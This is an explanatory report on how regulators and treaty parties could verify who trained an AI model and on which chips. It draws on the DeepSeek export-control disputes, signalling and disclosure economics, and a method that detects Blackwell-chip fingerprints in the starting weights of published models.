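# Proving which developer and which computers trained an AI model: costly tests and evidence that is hard to fake

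## What a developer may have to prove about a training run

Verifying AI training means establishing who trained a model, and on which computers, when the developer holds most of the evidence and may have reason to misstate it. A modern language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The computation that produces them, called a training run, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The United States restricts where the best of these chips may go, and some researchers want future laws and treaties to limit what developers may train with them. Such rules achieve little unless someone can find out what a given set of chips did, and outsiders now depend largely on what developers choose to tell them.

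In February 2026, for example, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. These are Nvidia's most advanced line, and US export controls bar them from China. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The US government also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal the chips' use. The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips, and published no evidence.

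Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond, and the Chinese embassy in Washington objected in general terms to the politicising of trade and technology. When Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry the next day whether the accusation was accurate, the spokesperson answered "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned" and pointed to China's known position on American chip exports, according to the transcript in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026). Nobody on record confirmed the accusation under their own name, and nobody denied it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, nevertheless treated it as established. Telegraph India, under the same headline, quoted him as saying that Chinese companies were "brazenly violating" the controls.

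In an earlier report, from December 2025, the technology news outlet The Information cited six people who described a smuggling route. According to The Decoder's summary, *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Dealers then took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the equipment was dismantled after it had cleared inspection. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such sites. The two accusations agree, but neither names its sources, so an outsider cannot tell whether they are independent. Finding no trace of Blackwell chips would not count against Washington's accusation either, because the official had forecast that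 result.

DeepSeek released its V4 models in preview on 24 April, and the public record became more confused. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the new model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, relying on Reuters, reported a narrower statement from Huawei that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model. It also noted that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had used Nvidia chips as well. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports that the company validated one technique for overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The speed gains it lists there are for running models, so the passage doesn't show which chips trained V4. The first technical evidence came in November, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the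 Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of the published weights.

### From a seed to released weights

Before training starts, the developer writes the code that fixes the model's shape, then picks an initialisation seed, a whole number such as 42. A pseudo-random generator turns the seed into billions of starting weights. Its output looks random but is always the same for the same input, so anyone who knows the seed, the code and how the work was divided among the chips can reproduce those weights.

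The developer then cuts the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts them in some order and feeds them to the model in batches. For V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, *DeepSeek-V4* gives a total of 32 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to 75.5 million tokens and stayed at that size for most of the run. Division gives at least 420,000 batches, and each batch leads to one update of the weights. The chips compute how far the model's predictions missed and in which direction each weight should move. For most of V4's weights the update has this form:

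W(t) = (1 − ηλ) · W(t−1) − η · O(t)

W(t) is the set of weights after step t, and O(t) is the direction of correction, which the chips compute from the current batch and earlier ones, with older batches counting less. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the constant λ shrinks every weight a little each time. DeepSeek raised η over the first 2,000 steps, held it at 0.00027 for most of the run and lowered it to a tenth of that near the end. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so changing the seed or the order of the batches changes the weights at every later step.

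The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, so that it can resume from there after a failure. It can also return to a checkpoint deliberately. When the model's error jumped suddenly during the training of V4, DeepSeek's system rolled back a short way and then trained for a while under a modified procedure. An accurate record of this run would therefore include computation whose results the company discarded. DeepSeek later trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them. An accusation about "the training" may concern any of these stages.

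Outsiders get only the released weights, and only if the developer publishes them. The developer keeps the seed, the starting weights, the data and their order, the intermediate checkpoints, the abandoned stretches of training and the list of chips, although a company that rents out the chips will know part of that list. A technical paper adds many figures, but these are also the developer's statements. A reader can check whether the figures are consistent, but can't tell from the paper alone whether they are true.

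### Prover, verifier and commitment

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to monitor large training runs, calls the two sides of such a dispute the prover and the verifier. The prover makes a claim about a run, and the verifier must decide whether to believe it. If DeepSeek told the Commerce Department that it had trained V4 on Huawei chips alone, DeepSeek would be the prover and the department the verifier. Shavit assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover answers questions and hands over files, but cheats where it expects nobody to look. Shavit's verifier can make requests of the prover, such as asking for information about its runs. In the February dispute, a news agency asked the questions, and DeepSeek could ignore them.

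A developer can strengthen its position before any dispute begins by publishing a commitment, a short code that fixes a record without revealing it. For example, the developer could write its seed and its list of chips into a file, then add a long random number so that nobody can discover the contents by testing likely guesses. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code and in practice gives a different code if a single character changes, and publishes the code on the day training starts. A year later it gives the file to the verifier, who computes the code again. If the developer has changed the seed from 42 to 43 in the meantime, the codes will not match. A commitment can only rule out later tampering, because the codes will still match if the file was false from the start.

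### Four claims that need different evidence

Public argument about DeepSeek's chips tends to run four claims together.

| Claim | In the DeepSeek case | What a party could produce in support |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | DeepSeek ran the training | Early checkpoints that nobody else holds |
| Chip type | The run used Blackwell chips, or Huawei chips | A trace in the weights; a statement signed by the chip |
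| Individual chips and place | These particular chips, in Inner Mongolia, did the work | Serial numbers that an inspector has matched to machines on site |
| Exclusivity | No other chips took part | No single item; only a complete account of all chips |

A name on a download page proves little about who trained a model, since anyone can copy a file of weights. A model can also have more than one trainer. A group that includes Huawei says it further trained V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's V4 models, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, adjusting all 1.6 trillion weights. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* traces the claim to the Shenzhen city government. If the claim is right, a truthful account of the resulting model's training has to name both DeepSeek and this group, and probably more than one kind of chip.

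The type of chip and its location are also separate facts to prove, and whether the training was legal may depend on the location. NDTV Profit's *Skirting US Curbs*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two large Chinese technology companies, have trained models on Nvidia chips that they lease in Singapore and Malaysia. Renting Blackwell hardware abroad did not appear to be illegal for Chinese companies in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Even perfect proof that V4 was trained on Blackwell chips would therefore support only half of the February accusation. The official also said the chips were in Inner Mongolia, and it is their presence in China that would point to a breach of the export ban.

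Claims about authorship, chip type and place each assert that some chip or record with a certain property exists, so a developer can support them by producing an example. The example may be forged, and much of the work on verification concerns how to make forgery expensive or impossible, but there is at least something to examine. A claim of exclusivity means that no chip in the world outside a certain list did any part of the run. A developer could produce any number of genuine records from Huawei chips and still have used another data centre that it never mentioned.

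A denial usually belongs to this last type, even when it sounds like a claim about chip type. "We did not use Blackwell chips" covers every Blackwell chip the company could have reached. Huawei's statement about V4-Flash, if true, does not contradict the February accusation, because one part of a run can take place on Ascend chips and another on Blackwells. The accuser needs to document only one Blackwell cluster well, but the accused company holds the documents. To prove a negative, a developer has to account for all the chips it could have used. Shavit proposes to show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by showing which other runs did, while tracking chips through the supply chain so that none are left out of the count.

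### Who asks, and what would satisfy them

An export-control authority wants to know what type of chip was used, where it was, and how it was bought. It can accuse a developer without proving that the run used only those chips, because a single unlawful shipment is a violation even if all the other chips were lawful. It can also act on intelligence that it never publishes, so its standard of proof may be lower than a sceptical public's. Its decisions don't depend on evidence alone. The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which American firms may not sell controlled goods without a licence. Morales (2026), in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*, reported in June that Washington was holding off from adding DeepSeek, apparently to avoid escalation with China. A month later, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*,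 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand. These are two accusations, and they need separate evidence about place and access.

The brand of chip hardly matters to a regulator whose rules depend on the amount of compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token and, by DeepSeek's account, was trained on 33 trillion tokens in its main phase, which makes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That would fall just below a threshold of 10²⁵, and roughly one trillion undeclared tokens would put the model over it. The developer would therefore have to prove that it used no more compute than it declared, which is another claim of exclusivity. A domestic regulator could probably still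 accept the developer's own records, since it can require companies to keep them and can punish false ones.

States that had signed a treaty on AI training could not rely on punishment in that way. Shavit therefore designs his scheme to withstand government hackers. He cites the START treaties on nuclear arms, under which Russia let American inspectors examine missiles at random in return for certainty about the American side. A treaty party would presumably insist on measurements that its own inspectors take or can check, and it would want exclusivity proved for a whole country, the hardest version of the claim.

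Buyers need much less proof. A bank that licenses a model mainly needs to know that the seller has the right to sell it and that sanctions will not cut off the service. A warranty that provides for damages may be enough, if the seller can afford to pay them.

Rival developers care most about authorship, which here includes what a model took from other models. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all complained that Chinese companies train on the output of their systems, a practice known as distillation. A rival can compare its own logs with the suspect model, but it has a commercial interest in the result. The accused developer is unlikely to open its training records to a competitor, so the two would need a third party that both trust.

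Those who ask for proof also differ in which errors they can tolerate. A test for Blackwell chips gives a false positive if it flags a model trained on Hopper chips, Nvidia's previous generation, and a false negative if it clears a model trained on Blackwells. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 models out of 100 were trained on forbidden chips, and that the test misses 20 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It then flags 8 models correctly and 9 wrongly. An authority that cut off the developers of all 17 would be wrong more often than right. A treaty party might tolerate the nine false alarms more easily than the two missed runs, as long as an inspection can clear up an alarm afterwards.

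## Why some evidence convinces even when its owner wants to deceive

The example of the 100 models assumed that the test's error rates were fixed, but developers will find out how a test works, and some will prepare for it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what a sceptical party can learn from one with a stake in the outcome. They wrote mostly about job applicants, salesmen and company managers, but their reasoning applies to a prover and a verifier with few changes.

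### A lie must cost more than the truth

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who can see applicants' education but not their ability before hiring them. Able applicants are worth 2 to the employer and the others 1. Acquiring y units of education costs an able applicant y/2 in money and effort, and costs the others y. In this example, education makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the standard raises an applicant's pay by 1. An able applicant will then acquire y* units if y*/2 is less than 1, and a less able one will not if y* is more than 1. Any standard between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly. At y* = 1.5, for example, meeting the standard costs an able applicant 0.75 and would cost the others 1.5, for the same gain of 1.

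The condition for a prover has the same form. Let B be what the prover gains if the verifier believes it, c_H what the evidence costs an honest prover, and c_F what it costs a prover whose claim is false. The evidence separates honest from dishonest provers when

c_H ≤ B < c_F

Education can separate able applicants from less able ones only if it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost every applicant y, any standard worth meeting for the able would be worth meeting for the rest. Spence shows that all of them may still acquire it, because the employer takes a lack of education as a sign of low ability. When half the applicants are less able, everyone will pay up to 0.5 for a qualification that gives the employer no information about their ability. A regulator could make this mistake by requiring a $10 million audit report that the auditor writes from the developer's own files,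 since a violator would pay the same as an honest developer. Once a standard separates the two groups, raising it doesn't help either. In Spence's example, a standard of 1.9 sorts applicants no better than one of 1.1, but it costs able applicants 0.95 instead of 0.55.

Evidence about a training run can be easier for an honest developer to provide than for a dishonest one to fake, because honest training produces much of it as a by-product. An honest developer has already saved checkpoints in case of failure, and it gives up little except some secrecy by handing over copies. A developer that wants to describe a run that never took place has to fabricate a consistent series of checkpoints. How much work that takes is a technical question, and the answer may change as forgery methods improve.

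The gain B depends on who is asking for the evidence. If a convincing forgery cost $20 million, that would deter a developer that wants a $5 million contract with a bank, but probably not one that stands to lose $2 billion from an export ban. Whether evidence is hard enough to forge therefore depends on what is at stake. Spence adds that a suitable standard must also be available. He notes that if education came only in blocks of one or three units, no standard would work, because one unit would not keep out the less able and three would cost the able 1.5 for a gain of 1.

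The 2023 study *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, was an early application of these ideas to AI policy. Among other things, it distinguishes money that a sender spends up front from public promises that would be embarrassing to break. It deals mainly with intentions, such as whether a company will put safety before speed. A training run, by contrast, is a past event by the time anyone disputes it, so it may have left traces that the developer can no longer alter.

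Spence calls an observable attribute a signal if the job applicant can change it and an index if the applicant cannot. He counts police and service records as indices because nobody can change them afterwards. The logs of a company that rented out the chips are also an index, as long as that company doesn't collude with the developer. The developer's own log is a signal, but publishing a commitment to part of it turns that part into an index from that day on.

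### Proof that nobody can forge

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) starts with a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box that could hold up to 100. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples after the sale and enforce a guarantee. If the seller says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged a higher price. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

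Suppose five developers each have an unforgeable list of their chips, and lawful chips supplied 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent of their computing. A regulator at first assumes that any silent developer is at the average, 50 per cent, so the developers at 100 and 75 gain by publishing their lists. The average among the silent then falls to 25, so the developer at 50 publishes too, and after that the developer at 25. Only the developer at 0 stays silent, and the regulator can work out why. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't require the regulator to have the power to compel anyone. Grossman, who describes a seller and a buyer, stresses that the buyer needs no past experience with the seller. But the buyer must know that the seller knows what is being sold.

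*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. This result requires that the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A claim of exclusivity fails this condition unless the verifier knows how many chips the developer had. Otherwise the verifier cannot see that anything is missing, so the developer can withhold evidence without it counting against them.

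Milgrom also considers a buyer who can examine only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. A verifier with time to read only 20 of 1,000 log files would be in this position if the developer chose the files. The verifier would do better to choose them itself, at random, after the developer has committed to all 1,000.

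The model has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores the salesman and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Milgrom sets it aside because a buyer is unlikely to ignore precise and relevant information. That assumption is reasonable in a shop but less certain in a dispute between governments, because a government may have settled its policy for other reasons. A developer that expects this has little reason to open its records.

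Disclosure also remains incomplete when it costs something. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, works through a model in which a manager knows the value u of a firm and must pay c to disclose it. The manager discloses only if u is above a threshold x, where disclosure and silence bring the same return:

x − c = E[u | u ≤ x]

The right-hand side is the average value of the firms that stay silent. Jiang assumes values are normally distributed. If they are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100, that average is x/2 and the threshold is 2c, so a cost of 10 keeps every firm below 20 silent. For an AI developer, much of c is the value of the trade secrets in its training transcript, the record of the seed, data order, settings, code and checkpoints. A method that lets a developer prove one fact without showing the transcript would protect honest developers'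 secrets. It would also lower c, which would make silence more suspicious.

### When a party may have nothing to show

Developers lose files, and some never kept good records. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. Part of the answer, as Jiang sets it out, is that outsiders cannot be sure the manager knows anything. In this model a manager has no information with probability p and must then stay silent. Otherwise the manager learns the firm's value and either discloses it truthfully or hides it. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of silence apart, so they value any silent firm at an average, y. Managers who know that their firm is worth less than y gain by saying nothing. The equilibrium value of y solves

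p(µ − y) = (1 − p) ∫ F(x) dx

where µ is the average value of all firms, F(x) is the share of firms worth x or less, and the integral runs from the lowest possible value up to y. If values lie evenly between 0 and 1, the solution is y = √p / (1 + √p), and a share √p of all managers stays silent. The table applies this to developers with compliance scores spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Developers who truly have no records | Score below which the others hide theirs | Developers who stay silent | Silent developers who are hiding something |
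|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |

Even if only one developer in 100 has truly lost its records, one in ten says nothing. Silence is strong evidence of something to hide, but a tenth of the silent developers have no records to disclose, and some of those may have complied fully. A duty to keep records would lower p, the share of developers without them, and make the excuse less believable. But the model treats p as fixed, while a developer can delete its own files and join the group that has none. A verifier therefore has reason to ask for commitments before anyone is under suspicion.

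News from elsewhere can expose a developer that pretends to have no records. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extend the analysis to investors who learn bad news independently. If management then publishes information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, investors can conclude that management had been withholding it. Suppose outside analysts claimed that a developer had trained a model entirely on Blackwell chips, and the developer answered with records made during the training, showing that Blackwells did only a tenth of the work. The records might reduce the penalty, but they would also prove that the developer had them when it earlier declined to comment.

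A developer without records can still offer a warranty. Grossman analyses warranties for goods whose quality nobody can verify at a reasonable cost, but which later produce an outcome that buyer and seller can both observe, such as a car breaking down. If a good outcome has probability π and the seller promises to pay w after a bad one, the promise costs the seller (1 − π)w on average. If a bank would lose $10 million when sanctions cut off a model it had licensed, a warranty for that sum would cost the developer $100,000 on average at a 1 per cent chance of sanctions, and $3 million at a 30 per cent chance.

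Grossman's result differs from Spence's because in equilibrium both good and bad sellers offer complete compensation. A buyer would take anything less as an attempt to mislead. The buyer doesn't learn the quality of the goods but no longer needs to. This would suit the bank, but a treaty party wants to know whether a forbidden run took place, and money may not make up for the military or technical advantage it has lost.

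### Evidence that a violator can forge at a price

Most training records are hard but not impossible to forge, and some developers are better placed to forge them than others. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, 1986) studies parties that can each imitate only certain others. For example, a developer with both Huawei and Blackwell chips can pass for one with only Huawei chips by leaving the Blackwells out of its records, but a developer with only Huawei chips cannot produce a message signed with a key inside a Blackwell chip. This makes an export ban on Blackwells harder to enforce, because developers can hide the banned chips they have.

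Green and Laffont found that partial imitation can also defeat a standard shortcut in designing rules, which is to consider only those under which everyone does best by telling the truth. Suppose that a violator can forge a patchy training record but not a complete one. A careful developer complied and kept all its logs. A careless developer complied but lost some of its logs, and it can re-run the missing stretch and present the result as original. If the verifier accepts patchy records, the violator passes. If it requires complete ones, the violator fails and both compliant developers pass, although the careless one must tell a small lie about the re-run stretch. No rule under which all three tell the truth separates the compliant developers from the violator as well.

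Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta reached a related result in *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022), for tests whose inputs a party can secretly falsify. The best test sets a stricter standard than the verifier needs, and some compliant parties falsify their inputs to meet it. It also gives non-compliant parties some chance of approval without falsifying, which reduces what they gain by forging. Suppose approval is worth $100 million to a violator, and a forgery that always works costs $80 million. If the verifier rejects every violator it recognises, they will all forge and pass. If it instead approves one recognised violator in four, forging adds only $75 million to a violator's expected gain, which is less than the forgery costs. The verifier then approves a quarter of violators instead of all of them, which a licensing office might accept but a treaty inspector would find hard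 to announce.

A verifier can also make less depend on any single piece of evidence. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (1989), by Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg, considers contracts in which only one side sees the true result and can pay to display a different one. That side stays honest as long as faking a better result would never earn it more than the faking costs. A verifier that can't raise c_F can therefore lower B instead. It might, for example, release a large export licence in small portions, each with its own check.

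When lying is possible but costly, some exaggeration may do little damage. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) describes senders who all inflate their claims somewhat and a receiver who allows for it. If every developer understated its compute by a tenth, and the verifier knew this, the verifier could correct the figures. This correction fails at the end of the scale, where the best parties and the nearly best make the same top claim, so the verifier can't tell them apart. "We used no forbidden chips" is such a claim, because zero is the lowest number a developer can report.

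### How much a pass should change the verifier's mind

A verifier often has to act on a test that some violators can pass. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass supports honesty. It is the probability that an honest developer passes divided by the probability that a violator does. Multiplying the earlier odds that a developer is honest by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. Milgrom ranks pieces of news by such ratios and shows that the ranking holds whatever the receiver believed at first. Two governments with very different suspicions about DeepSeek could therefore agree on how far a test result should shift their odds, if they agreed on the two probabilities.

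Suppose honest developers pass with probability 0.99 and violators with probability 0.001. The ratio is 990. If 10 developers in 100 are violators, the odds of honesty are 9 to 1 before the test and 8,910 to 1 after a pass. Now suppose that a fifth of the violators can forge a pass and succeed with probability 0.9. The probability that a violator passes becomes

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.1808

and the ratio falls to 0.99 / 0.1808, or about 5.5. The odds after a pass are now only 49 to 1, so that about one passing developer in 50 is a violator, where it was one in 8,900 before.

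Better laboratory accuracy would not fix this. Even if the test never passed a violator by accident, the ratio would still be 5.5, because almost all the wrong passes come from forgers. To reach a ratio of 100, the verifier would have to reduce the share of violators who can forge to about 1 per cent. Repeating the test does not help if the same forgery works every time. A second test that requires a different forgery is more useful. If violators who can forge one are no more or less likely to be able to forge the other, the two ratios multiply to about 30. Failing the test remains almost as strong evidence of a violation as it was without forgers. A violator was about 100 times as likely to fail as an honest developer when nobody could forge, and is still 82 times as likely with the forgers included.

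Violators forge when their cost c_F is below the gain B, so the share who forge depends on B as well as on the test. If the cost of forgery varies evenly among violators from zero to $500 million, a fifth of them will forge when a pass is worth $100 million, as in the example. When a pass is worth $500 million, practically all of them will, and the likelihood ratio drops to 0.99 / 0.9, or 1.1, which makes the test almost worthless even though nothing in the laboratory has changed.

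### Costly tests and unfakeable tests

A test is costly if passing it with a false claim costs more than passing it with a true one. Anyone who relies on such a test should state both costs and the largest gain from deception at which the test still deters it. A test is unfakeable if no false claim can pass it as long as stated assumptions hold. The definition includes these assumptions because no test is unfakeable without them.

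The firmest assumptions are physical laws. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip answers a question within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip's owner cannot get around this limit, however much it spends. But a nearby machine could have answered in the chip's place, so the verifier also needs the answer to contain something that only the right chip could have sent.

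Cryptography can supply such evidence, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. For instance, a commitment is binding only if the developer cannot find a second file that gives the same short code. Cryptographers believe this is true of the functions now in use because years of attempts to break them have failed, but they have no proof. They have had to abandon older functions. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, once a standard function.

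Other tests depend on custody, meaning control over an instrument or a key. A power meter at a data centre is reliable only if nobody with an interest in the result has tampered with it, and a signature from inside a chip is weak evidence if someone has copied the key. Meters and keys are protected by seals, guards, factories and inspectors, all of which people can evade or corrupt. Secure custody will probably be the weakest assumption in many schemes.

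A forger needs to break only one assumption and will choose the cheapest. If a meter's readings rest on sound cryptography and one technician's honesty, a false reading costs only as much as bribing the technician. The meter is then a costly test, and c_F is the bribe. Conversely, Spence remarks that some characteristics people could alter, such as home ownership, work as indices in credit markets because altering them would cost far more than the loan is worth. The line between the two kinds of test therefore depends on the stakes. Tampering with a sealed meter may be too expensive for a company in a contract dispute but affordable for a government that wants to hide a training run.

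## Traces of the hardware in the finished weights

A developer can edit its own files but not the copies of a published model that other people have already downloaded, which makes those copies an index in Spence's sense. On 12 November 2026 the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs used such copies to test the accusations against DeepSeek and others. It reported that six models released since April by four Chinese developers contain a numerical pattern that matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper generation. The six are DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* describes the group's head, Will DePue, as a former OpenAI researcher.

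The pattern comes from the start of a training run, when a chip generates the model's random starting weights. DePue's method recovers some of those weights from the finished model, then searches for the seed and type of chip that would have produced them.

### How a chip's layout gets into the starting weights

Most developers who train on Nvidia chips use a software library called PyTorch, which creates random numbers on these chips with a generator named Philox. The chip divides a job into many small parts, called threads. Philox computes each random number from the seed, the thread's ID and how many numbers that thread has already drawn. It can compute any number in the sequence without computing the ones before it, so all the threads can run at once.

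The threads take turns along the list of weights. If there are T threads and everything is counted from zero, then the weight at position e comes from thread e mod T (the remainder when e is divided by T), as that thread's draw number ⌊e/T⌋ (the result of the division, rounded down):

w(e) = σ · G(s, e mod T, ⌊e/T⌋)

Here s is the seed, G is the generator's output converted to a bell curve, and σ sets the typical size of the starting weights. The table shows the first eight positions for a chip with four threads and a chip with six.

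| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 4: thread, draw | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| T = 6: thread, draw | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 4, 0 | 5, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Even with the same seed, the two chips produce the same numbers only at positions 0 to 3. Position 5, for example, holds the second number drawn by thread 1 on the first chip, but the first number drawn by thread 5 on the other.

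On a real chip, T depends on the number of streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which Nvidia divides its processors. Tom's Hardware reports that PyTorch runs 2,048 threads on each block for large sets of weights, and it also gives the block counts in the next table. The thread totals and the last column are calculated.

| Chips | Blocks | Threads (T) | Source of the weight at position 1,000,000 |
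|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | Thread 188,992, draw 3 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | Thread 90,688, draw 3 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | Thread 66,112, draw 3 |

All three groups agree on the first 270,336 positions, so distinguishing them requires a larger set of weights. The method also can't distinguish chips with the same number of blocks, so a lawfully exported H200 and a smuggled H100 would leave the same trace.

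### Why some starting values survive

A language model has a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. During training, the chips look up only the rows for tokens in the current batch and apply corrections only to those rows. Vocabularies usually include some reserved tokens that never occur in the training text, so the correction O(t) in the update formula given earlier is zero for their rows at every step.

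The formula also shrinks weights slightly at each step. If this shrinking applied to an unused row, it would reduce every number in the row by the same proportion. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the pattern would still be detectable. In V4-Flash, hundreds of unused rows remained unchanged, bit for bit, so the shrinking cannot have applied to them.

Rows for rare tokens change a little and keep a weaker resemblance to their starting values. Even a weak resemblance can be enough, because a searcher can compare thousands of numbers at once. The conference paper *SeedPrints* finds that the seed also leaves a detectable bias in a model's predictions throughout training, but uses it to trace a model's descent.

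Besides the seed and T, the searcher has to guess whether the generator had already supplied numbers for other parts of the model, and whether the developer had split a large table across several chips. DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, enough, for example, to try each of the 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds with 1,400 different layouts.

### What physical chips reproduced

Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that DePue found the same seed in V4-Flash and in DeepSeek-V3, the company's model from December 2024. The seed therefore could not explain any difference between the two models. DePue ran unmodified PyTorch with this seed on a Hopper H100 and a Blackwell B300.

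The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. According to a Russian news report, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), 16 of the other 24 rows correlated strongly with the B300's output, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. The H100 reproduced none of the V4-Flash rows. For V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 did not. When DePue changed the seed by one, the matches disappeared.

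Training had altered nearly all of V4-Flash, and DePue chose the 469 rows because they seemed to have escaped it. The 445 matches therefore do not mean that 95 per cent of the model is unchanged. For Kimi K3 he had only 13 such rows, and a rented GB200 reproduced all of them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, describes the agreement for K3 as a very high correlation, slightly weaker than a bit-for-bit match. For the other four models DePue relied on computed matches.

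In the results from Unemployment Labs, all four developers move from Hopper to Blackwell, at different times.

| Developer | Last main model that matches Hopper | First that matches Blackwell | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | 148 and 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
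| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

DeepSeek's two V4 models have different block counts, so the company apparently had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell machine. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with further training, which would reduce the six models to five runs. Most of the weights in another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, are from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* claims that most of the models used a mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips, but K2.7-Code is the only example it gives.

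The method does not find Blackwell everywhere. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper.

### Luck among six trillion attempts

A search this wide will turn up accidental matches. Statisticians use sigmas, or standard deviations, to measure how far a result is from the average expected by chance. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery at 5 sigma, but among six trillion unrelated candidates, about 1.7 million would exceed that threshold by chance.

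A correlation of 0.2 sounds weak, but over enough values it is far beyond luck. Between unrelated lists of n numbers, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For a row of 4,096 independent values, a correlation of 0.2 therefore scores

z = r√n = 0.2 × 64 = 12.8

An unrelated candidate has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³⁸ of reaching 12.8 sigma. Multiplying this by six trillion, the number of attempts, gives a chance of at most 5 × 10⁻²⁵ that any unrelated candidate would score so high. A correlation of 0.2 means that the starting values account for only 4 per cent of the variation in the row, so a tester can still identify the seed and the layout from a row that training has almost completely overwritten.

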